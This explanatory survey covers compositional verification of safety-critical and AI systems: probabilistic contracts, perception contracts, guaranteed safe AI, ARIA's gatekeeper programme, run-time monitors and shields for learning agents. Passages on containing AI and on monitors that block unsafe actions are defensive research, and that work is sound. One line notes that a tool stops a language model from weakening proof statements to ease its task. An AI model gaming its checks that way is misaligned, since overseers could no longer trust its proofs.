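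*Probabilistic Contracts* by Legay, Delahaye and Caillaud (2011) covers both reliability and availability, and reduces the checks to standard verification problems. More recently, Hampus and Nyberg have proposed a general theory of contracts with probabilities, which they consider necessary because hardware faults, message delays, machine learning and human behaviour all introduce chance into real systems.

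The probability that a control system meets a requirement seldom has an exact formula, so *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) replaces it with a stricter condition that an optimisation program can handle. Such a condition can be much stricter than necessary. In the example of the two rooms, the local check leaves a margin of 1 degree for an error w. If w has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of exceeding the margin to 0.09, whatever the distribution. If w is normally distributed, the true chance is about 0.0009. A design that meets the requirement under the general bound is safe, but relying on that bound might lead an engineer to reject an acceptable design.

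### Why the scheduler matters

In a *probabilistic automaton*, the components make random moves. When a state offers several steps, a *scheduler* picks one, and chance then determines the next state. The scheduler represents everything the model leaves open, such as which process runs next or what the environment sends, and its choices may depend on the whole history. A component satisfies a property with probability 0.98 only if the probability is at least 0.98 under every scheduler.

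Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, adapted the rule that learning tools use for finite-state components. Write ⟨A⟩≥p M ⟨G⟩≥q when G holds with probability at least q under every scheduler of M that makes A hold with probability at least p. Here A and G are safety properties. The rule is that

⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩≥p and ⟨A⟩≥p M₂ ⟨G⟩≥q together give ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩≥q.

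In their example, a controller M₁ switches off a device M₂. The controller should send *warn* and then *shutdown*, but with probability 0.2 it omits the warning. The device always switches off correctly after a warning and fails with probability 0.1 without one. Let A be "*warn* comes before *shutdown*" and G be "the device never fails". The controller satisfies A with probability 0.8. If A holds with probability at least 0.8, the device fails with probability at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The composed system therefore satisfies G with probability at least 0.98.

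When the tool checks the device alone, the device's scheduler stands in for the controller. Because the controller sometimes omits the warning, the check has to include schedulers that choose at random, such as one that picks *warn* 80% of the time and *shutdown* 20%. A linear program can do this efficiently. If the tool considered only schedulers that never choose at random, each would either always send the warning first, so the device never fails, or never send it, so A is false. The tool would conclude that G holds with probability 1 whenever A holds, and the rule would give the wrong answer for the whole system.

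The proof of the rule uses the same idea. Any scheduler of the composed system determines how each component behaves, and this *projection* onto a component preserves the probability of any property that concerns only that component's actions. The first premise then implies that A holds with probability at least p, and the second implies that G holds with probability at least q.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared their method with PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, on a consensus protocol and on Zeroconf. In the consensus protocol, three processes use coin flips to reach agreement. In Zeroconf, a new device chooses a network address that no other device is using.

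| Model | States | Time, whole model | Time, with contracts | Chance of error, whole model | Upper bound, with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, smaller | 1.4 million | 18,971 s | 29.6 s | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Consensus, largest | 2.0 billion | out of memory | 472 s | unknown | 0.0006 |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1.9 million | 592 s | 108 s | 0.00000000095 | 0.000009 |
| Zeroconf with a deadline | 0.67 million | 46 s | 89 s | 0.000059 | 0.00021 |

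The consensus results are the strongest evidence for the method, because it was over 600 times faster on the smaller model and lost no accuracy. On Zeroconf with 8 probes, the method was faster, but its bound on the chance of error was more than 9,000 times the true value. With a deadline, it was also slower, because the linear programs became large.

Another of their rules is for components that share no actions and therefore act independently. If each component has its own guarantee, the chance that both guarantees fail is at most the product of their separate chances of failing. Backups depend on this kind of reasoning. Two sensors that each fail in 10% of runs both fail in 1% of runs if their failures are independent, but in 10% if the same rain blinds both. Independence made hardly any difference in the earlier case, where both parts had to work.

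These rules assume that the probabilities are known. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) extends them to models with uncertain probabilities. An unknown probability may be fixed for the whole run, or "nature" may choose it at each step from an allowed set. In the second case, the rules remain sound if nature's choices can depend on the past and the allowed sets are convex, which for a single probability means having no gaps. Suppose a radio may lose 10% or 30% of its messages but nothing in between. In the composed system, nature can choose between the two based on the state of another component. Viewed alone, the radio might then lose 20%, which its own model does not allow.

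### What a controller needs from a camera

Nobody can write a complete specification for a network that reads camera images, because the specification would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a lane. But the controller that uses the network's output needs only a much weaker specification, which an engineer can calculate.

Let d be a car's distance in metres to the right of the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left, and suppose it must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the network estimates d as y, and the controller steers back by half the estimate, so d becomes d − 0.5y. By Hoare's assignment rule, the car is still within its limits after the step exactly when −1 ≤ d − 0.5y ≤ 1 before it, which means

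2d − 2 ≤ y ≤ 2d + 2.

This is the weakest assumption about the network that is sufficient for the controller. In the centre of the lane, an error of 2 metres is harmless. At the right-hand limit, where d = 1, the estimate may be up to 3 metres too high, but it must not place the car left of the centre. A single error limit for all positions would have to be 1 metre.

A *perception contract* has this form. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map from each state to a set of allowed estimates, with two conditions that apply over a chosen region of states:

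- *Correctness:* if the estimate is in the allowed set, the controller keeps the system inside the region.
- *Conformance:* in every state in the region and every environment under consideration, the network's estimate is in the allowed set.

The inequality above proves correctness for the toy car. Conformance concerns the network itself, and in practice engineers can only test it. Miao and colleagues describe earlier work on lane keeping in which researchers built the contract from data, verified correctness by analysing the program, and checked conformance on recorded inputs and outputs. Other researchers have analysed vision-guided taxiing with weakest preconditions, a closely related idea. Because conformance is only tested, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats a contract for a learned component as a record of what its designers assumed and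 intended, not as a guarantee.

A perception contract must also state the conditions it covers. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to find the states and surroundings in which an aircraft can land safely by camera and a drone can fly through a series of gates. The algorithm can also find conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

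Miao and colleagues use perception contracts while the car is driving. The true state is then unknown, so they work backwards from the estimate to the set of states that could have produced it. If the network estimates a gap of 30 metres, and gaps of 22 to 33 metres can produce that estimate, the controller acts as if the gap were 22 metres. They tested this on simulated cruise control in varied weather, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. The correction made 33 of them (73%) safe, and the corrected trips took 2.8% longer on average.

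They attribute the other 12 failures to imperfect conformance, meaning that the true state was sometimes outside the set of possible states that another neural network had learned from data. The original system failed in all 45 scenarios, so 73% is the share of those failures that were avoided and doesn't show how often an ordinary trip is safe.

### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

In a real system, some components usually come with a proof, others with test results, and others only with a manufacturer's datasheet. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines all three kinds of evidence. For every contract, the tool records a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds, and a *confidence* c in that bound.

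- For a *test*, the tool simulates randomly drawn scenes and calculates p from the numbers of passes and failures.
- For a *proof*, which the proof assistant Lean checks, p and c are both 1.
- For an *assumption*, the engineer supplies p and c.

A confidence of 99.9% means that if a team repeated the whole series of tests many times, the calculated bound would be too high at most once in 1,000 times.

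When two contracts are composed, the new bound is p₁ + p₂ − 1 and the new confidence is c₁·c₂. The first formula is the union bound, so it holds however the components' failures are related. The second requires the evidence for the two contracts to be independent, which it would not be if a team tested both on the same simulated runs. Independence matters little here, because the union bound on two confidences of 99.9% also gives 99.8%.

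The first case study is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to 0.1 metres when the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when no rain or snow is falling. If both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. This reasoning covers 35% of the scenes without tests, and the tool used its eight hours of simulation on the other 65%.

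Simulation gave a lower bound of 95.59% on the probability that the distance estimate is accurate. Vin and colleagues proved the controller's contract and assumed that the brakes work as specified with probability at least 99%. The bound for the whole car is therefore 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor specifications, the same amount of simulation gave a bound of 91.55%.

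Vin and colleagues say the lower figure comes from testing the system as a whole. But according to the evidence listed in their appendix, that version also tested only the distance estimate and then added the same assumption about the brakes. The comparison therefore measures the value of the sensor specifications, not of dividing the system. Testing the whole car might have given a better bound than 94.59%, because an error of more than 0.1 metres doesn't always bring the car too close.

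The second case study, a drone that flies along a wall in the wind, includes a test of the whole system. In eight hours the tool simulated 1,752 flights without a failure, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the success rate, with 99.9% confidence. In the contract version, assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands cover 53% of the scenes. The tool counted the covered scenes it drew as passes and simulated 1,738 flights in the remaining scenes, again without a failure. The total of 3,718 passes raised the lower bound to 99.81%, so the upper bound on the failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19%.

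Here the contracts replaced about 2,000 extra flights. But the tool never simulates the scenes that the assumptions cover. If a sensor is less accurate in those scenes than its datasheet specifies, the bound may be wrong, and these tests can't detect the error. Both bounds also apply only to the simulator and the team's chosen distribution of scenes.

Writing the proofs used to be a large part of the work. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the car's Lean proofs by hand, while Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. The verification tool generates the statements to be proved directly from the contracts, so a language model can't make its task easier by weakening the statements.

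When the surroundings change, a bound from the old distribution may no longer apply. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate how likely it is to carry over:

1. From recorded runs, they estimate a range for each probability that describes the vision system's errors. The ranges are wide enough to contain the true values with a chosen confidence.
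2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of safety for any values in those ranges.
3. With data from the new environment, they estimate the chance that its error probabilities also lie in the ranges.

The result might be a 90% chance that at least 95% of runs in the new environment are safe. If the new environment is very different from the old one, the 90% figure falls and the 95% figure stays the same. Wider ranges raise the 90% figure but usually lower the 95% figure. In tests on two simulated tasks, the method reliably distinguished changed environments from familiar ones.

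### Learned controllers with certificates

A neural network can also learn to control a machine, and a second network can learn a certificate that the controller is safe. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a certificate that works like a Lyapunov function for random systems. The certificate is a nonnegative function V of the system's state. V is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in unsafe states, and it falls on average at every step until the system reaches its target.

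The system then reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with 1 coin in a game with unfavourable odds and has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins. The bound covers a run of any length, so it avoids adding up a small risk at every step. Žikelić and colleagues also proved a tighter bound, which in one example raises the guaranteed probability for λ = 100 from 99% to 99.87%.

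In the test, a simulated robot had to cross a grid of nine rooms without touching certain walls, while random noise disturbed every move. A single controller for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the method could not certify it. The method then learned a separate controller for each short leg between rooms. It certified nine legs, with probability bounds from 57.7% to 75.1%, and found a route made of three of them. The bounds for those three legs were 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole route.

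The legs' bounds can be multiplied without assuming independence, because each bound applies from every starting point in a small square, however the robot got there, and each leg ends in the square where the next one begins. But the product shrinks quickly as legs are added, and ten legs at 99% each would give only about 90%. It can also be very cautious, since none of the plotted runs along the certified route touched a wall. The guarantee requires exact knowledge of the robot's equations of motion and the distribution of the noise.

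Later methods for networks of components don't need the components' equations. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) derives a certificate for each component from data, then uses a small-gain condition to combine them into a certificate for the whole network that holds however long the network runs. In *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) train neural certificates for the components and add a condition on the connections between them.

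Without equations, a team normally has to test a very dense grid of states to rule out failures between the tested points. Alavi and colleagues avoid this by requiring components to be *monotone*, so that raising a state or an input never lowers the next state. The first room is monotone because extra warmth in either room never makes it cooler. If both deviations are between −10 and 10, its next deviation is highest when both are 10 and lowest when both are −10. Measuring those two cases gives 9 and −9, and every other case must lie in between, even if nobody knows the formula 0.5x + 0.4y. The room whose air conditioner cools it when its neighbour warms up is not monotone, so two such measurements would not be enough.

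## World models assembled from verified submodels, from 2024

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this kind of verification to AI systems in general, under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. A safety specification defines which consequences predicted by the world model are acceptable. Before the AI's output takes effect, a verifier has to prove that the output meets the specification in the world model, or at least put a reliable upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

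Without a world model, a verifier can only check how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it could confirm that a controller never opens a dam's gate more than halfway, but not that the town downstream stays dry. The world model should therefore cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should allow too many outcomes rather than too few.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to build world models from parts, partly because deriving everything from physics would take too much computation. Parts can also deserve different amounts of trust. On their scale from 0 to 5, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, a causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws is at level 4. A modular model can combine a strict submodel of a sensor with a much looser one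 of the people around it. The verifier can divide its proofs in the same way, but learned components often have no specification, so Dalrymple and colleagues point to methods that automatically infer the contracts between components.

### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original thesis, from early 2024, centred on a *gatekeeper*. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) describes this as AI designed to identify and reduce safety risks. The most capable AI would stay contained in a secure facility and produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. One organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. ARIA hoped for a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

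ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the capabilities the winner would have developed would appear anyway, and he had thought he would probably not choose a winner.

Version 2.0 of the thesis, which Ammann wrote in May 2026, moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity, where HACMS had already shown that verified software could withstand professional hackers. As a demonstration, Dalrymple suggests a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids, whose control links increasingly run over the internet instead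 of dedicated wires.

Ammann argues that the tools need a common language for combining different kinds of model, because choosing any one existing notation would limit what the programme could cover. The language should come with "a library of composability results". She compares the most ambitious version of the language to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, on which SQL databases are based.

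Such a library could contain results like the theorem about certified wiring diagrams. It would also have to record each theorem's conditions, such as delays in loops or independent random inputs.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, of which 7 have closed. It still describes the language definition, a single dissertation-length document, as an intended output. The published results include Capucci and Myers's rules for composition. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

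### Three submodels of a power grid

An example with invented numbers shows what a composed model could be used to prove. A single power line, which can safely carry 125 megawatts (MW), supplies a town in summer. Separate teams model the weather, the town's demand and the network. T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, D is the demand in MW, and F is the power entering the line in MW, including losses along the line.

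| Submodel | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | none | T ≤ 30 |
| Demand | T ≤ 35 | D ≤ 60 + 2T |
| Network | D ≤ 120 | F ≤ 1.04·D |

The demand submodel doesn't predict what anyone will do. It allows any demand up to a limit, which rises with the temperature because people switch on air conditioners. The system guarantee, F ≤ 125, follows in three steps:

1. The weather submodel guarantees T ≤ 30, which satisfies the demand submodel's assumption.
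2. The demand submodel then guarantees D ≤ 60 + 2·30 = 120, which satisfies the network's assumption.
3. The network then guarantees F ≤ 1.04·120 = 124.8.

The contracts form a chain, so the proof needs no circular rule. But even a correct proof can give the wrong answer about the real town.

The network submodel has no temperature input, although real lines can carry less power in hot weather because they lose heat more slowly. Suppose the safe limit falls by 1 MW for every degree above 20. Overloads then become possible at about 27 degrees, and at 30 degrees the limit is 115 MW but the line may have to carry 124.8 MW. No check fails, because no contract mentions this effect. If the network team adds T to its interface, the problem shows up, because at 30 degrees the line can deliver only 115/1.04 = 110.6 MW and the demand submodel allows 120 MW.

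The teams may also mean different things by "demand". Suppose the demand team means the hourly average, while the network team means the demand at each moment. Both use megawatts, so checking the units doesn't reveal the difference. If demand briefly rises 8% above an hourly average of 120 MW, it reaches 129.6 MW and the line has to carry 134.8 MW.

If a heatwave brings 36 degrees, the weather submodel's guarantee is false and the temperature is outside the range that the demand submodel assumes, so the contracts don't guarantee anything about D. The formula gives 132 MW, but nobody has checked it above 35 degrees. If the weather team had allowed for temperatures up to 38 degrees, step 1 would have failed, and the contracts could have exposed this problem in advance.

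### Is safety non-compositional?

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) argues more generally that validating components individually and then composing them gives no formal guarantee about the whole, however carefully engineers design the components.

His model consists of capabilities and rules for combining them. Each rule lists some capabilities that, when all are present, make another one available. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything that the rules can eventually produce from it. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

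The counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can reach f. For example, u₁ could be reading patients' records, u₂ sending email outside the hospital, and f leaking the records.

The theorem shows that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. This can happen only if some rule has at least two inputs. If every rule had only one, anything two agents could reach together would also be reachable by one of them alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

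The theorem does not apply to contracts with explicit assumptions. Spera calls an agent safe if it is safe by itself, which leaves out the assumption about its environment. A contract for the first agent would assume that nothing else supplies u₂ and guarantee that f stays unreachable. The second agent supplies u₂, so an engineer checking the contracts against each other would find that the assumption fails. The two suppliers whose tasks shared a processor had also left out such an assumption.

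Spera objects that assume-guarantee reasoning checks a fixed system against a stated property, whereas AI agents keep acquiring new capabilities. This does require more checks, since each new tool may break an assumption. A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to know the rule that u₁ and u₂ produce f. If nobody does, no contract will exclude the combination, just as no contract covered the effect of heat on the power line. Spera's method has the same limitation because it starts from a list of rules.

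To test a group of agents, he pools their capabilities and looks for a *minimal unsafe set*, such as u₁ and u₂. His closure algorithm can recognise such a set quickly, by running once on the whole set and once with each member removed, although he states that the problem is coNP-complete, which would make it very hard in general. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is the hard part, since there can be exponentially many.

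Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step requiring two or more capabilities at once. The figure doesn't show how many of these combinations are dangerous. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and the paper lists a provisional patent on the method.

### Proofs about models and facts about the world

In 1985, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof of correctness relates a program to a model, and that no proof can establish that the model fits the world. His best-known example is an American early-warning system that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 after its radar detected the rising moon.

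Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the distinction a logical form in 1997. A requirement R describes what people want in the world, such as "the power line never overheats". A specification S describes what the machine does where it meets the world. Getting from one to the other takes knowledge K about the world:

S and K together imply R.

A verifier can check this implication and whether the machine meets S, but not whether K is true. For the power line, K includes the 125 MW limit and the claim that the temperature never exceeds 30 degrees.

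A proof must be about the machine that people use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists this among the things every proof depends on. Ammann raises the same issue for proofs that pass between organisations, because the recipient needs good reason to believe that a proof is about this system and not another.

Dalrymple and colleagues estimate how much the guarantee weakens when the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-hour steps and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day but 0.016% for a year. One remedy they suggest is to deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The estimate still depends on ε, which someone has to justify.

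### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A *run-time monitor* compares the model's assumptions with sensor data. When it detects a false assumption, the system needs a safe way to respond. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off a moving self-driving car's controller would be dangerous. They want a trustworthy backup whose world model makes weaker assumptions and which can bring the system to a safe state.

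The town's backup could be to disconnect a factory that has agreed to this. If disconnecting it takes an hour and the temperature can rise by 3 degrees in that time, the alarm has to go off at 27 degrees instead of 30.

Monitors also detect only what someone chose to measure. A thermometer would detect the heatwave, but the network team would need to measure the line itself to learn that its safe limit had fallen. A meter that records demand every second would reveal the confusion about hourly averages.

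*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents. Run-time monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover just one step or a short period. One of the studies found that blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

Teams can also test submodels against data before using them, as Lützow and colleagues did with a car's brakes. Past measurements might show that demand sometimes exceeds 60 + 2T. But if the temperature never exceeded 30 degrees when they were taken, they contain no evidence about demand at 36 degrees.

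A third option is to allow for more uncertainty in the submodel. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can assign probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller can't. To handle Knightian uncertainty, the model can include a set of possibilities, all of which the proof must cover. If demand may exceed the formula by 10 MW, the line may have to carry 1.04·130 = 135.2 MW and the proof fails. The original contracts allow an error of only about 0.2 MW, so the town would need a bigger line or a way to reduce demand.

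### Shields for learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so without protection it may have to make dangerous mistakes before it learns to avoid them. A *shield* prevents this by blocking unsafe actions. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) measured the effects of building a shield from parts.

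In the simulated tasks, an agent moves around a grid without knowing exactly where it is. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. Even a model with 65 states has more than 10^19 possible sets of states, so building a large shield takes a great deal of computation.

Carr and colleagues divided each grid into quadrants and computed a shield for each quadrant's submodel. Each submodel includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block a step into a trap there. The next shield takes over once the agent has crossed, so it must have a safe action for every state where the agent might arrive. The agent may take only actions that all the shields permit. The proof is by induction over time. If the agent has avoided every trap so far, each state it could enter next belongs to a submodel whose shield has already excluded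 traps.

| Task | States in whole model | Time, one shield | Time, shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, smallest | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze with traps, larger | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Escape from a robot | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept a robot | 49,235 | over 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues report that they can handle environments about 100 times larger than earlier methods could. Their published state counts show a smaller gain. Depending on the task, the largest model of known size that they solved in parts has about 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest they solved whole.

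Agents without a shield broke the safety rules an average of 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with a single or divided shield never did. During training, agents with a divided shield completed 75% of runs, compared with 90% for those with a single shield and 25% for those with none. After training, agents with either kind of shield completed 95%.

Building the shield requires knowing which moves are possible but not how likely they are. Carr and colleagues warn that the agent may still violate the rules if the model's possible moves differ from the real ones. The experiments don't test how often this would happen in practice, because Carr and colleagues derived the shields from the same models that they simulated.

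### Can a world model cover an open-ended environment?

The original proposal covers much more complex environments than a grid with known traps. Its examples include a medical agent with a model of the human body and a climate agent that designs geoengineering schemes. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a critical essay, notes that the proposal would go far beyond the models that structural engineers use for bridges and buildings. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics couldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable.

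They propose leaving human behaviour open, as the demand submodel does, and proving safety for everything people might do within some set. This works when it is enough to know the limits of people's behaviour. It is much less useful for a chatbot, because hardly any useful advice is provably harmless if users may do anything with it.

They also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for such plans, they argue, it must be possible to model it accurately enough. But an AI planner needs to predict only what affects its own goal, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant harm, including side effects that don't matter to the plan. The planner's model also needn't be one that people can audit.

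*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a fixed, sound proof system can't verify some cases because they contain more information than it can handle, and that more computing power can't remove this limit. The limit is a problem for a verifier that has to judge arbitrary cases, but it matters less to engineers who can choose a simpler design they know how to verify.

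Proponents' expectations about proofs have held up better. In a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a collaborator of Max Tegmark cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The collaborator predicted that many safety applications would follow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

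World models can also be smallest for software. To translate a program from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues need to model only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Results like Anthropic's therefore support ARIA's move into cybersecurity more than they support models of medicine or the climate. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, has also shifted its focus to security.

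For scientific models where causes are uncertain, such as models of epidemics and economies, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. If the teams stated exactly what they measured, a consistency check could reveal that two submodels use "demand" in different senses, but not that every submodel leaves out an effect of heat.
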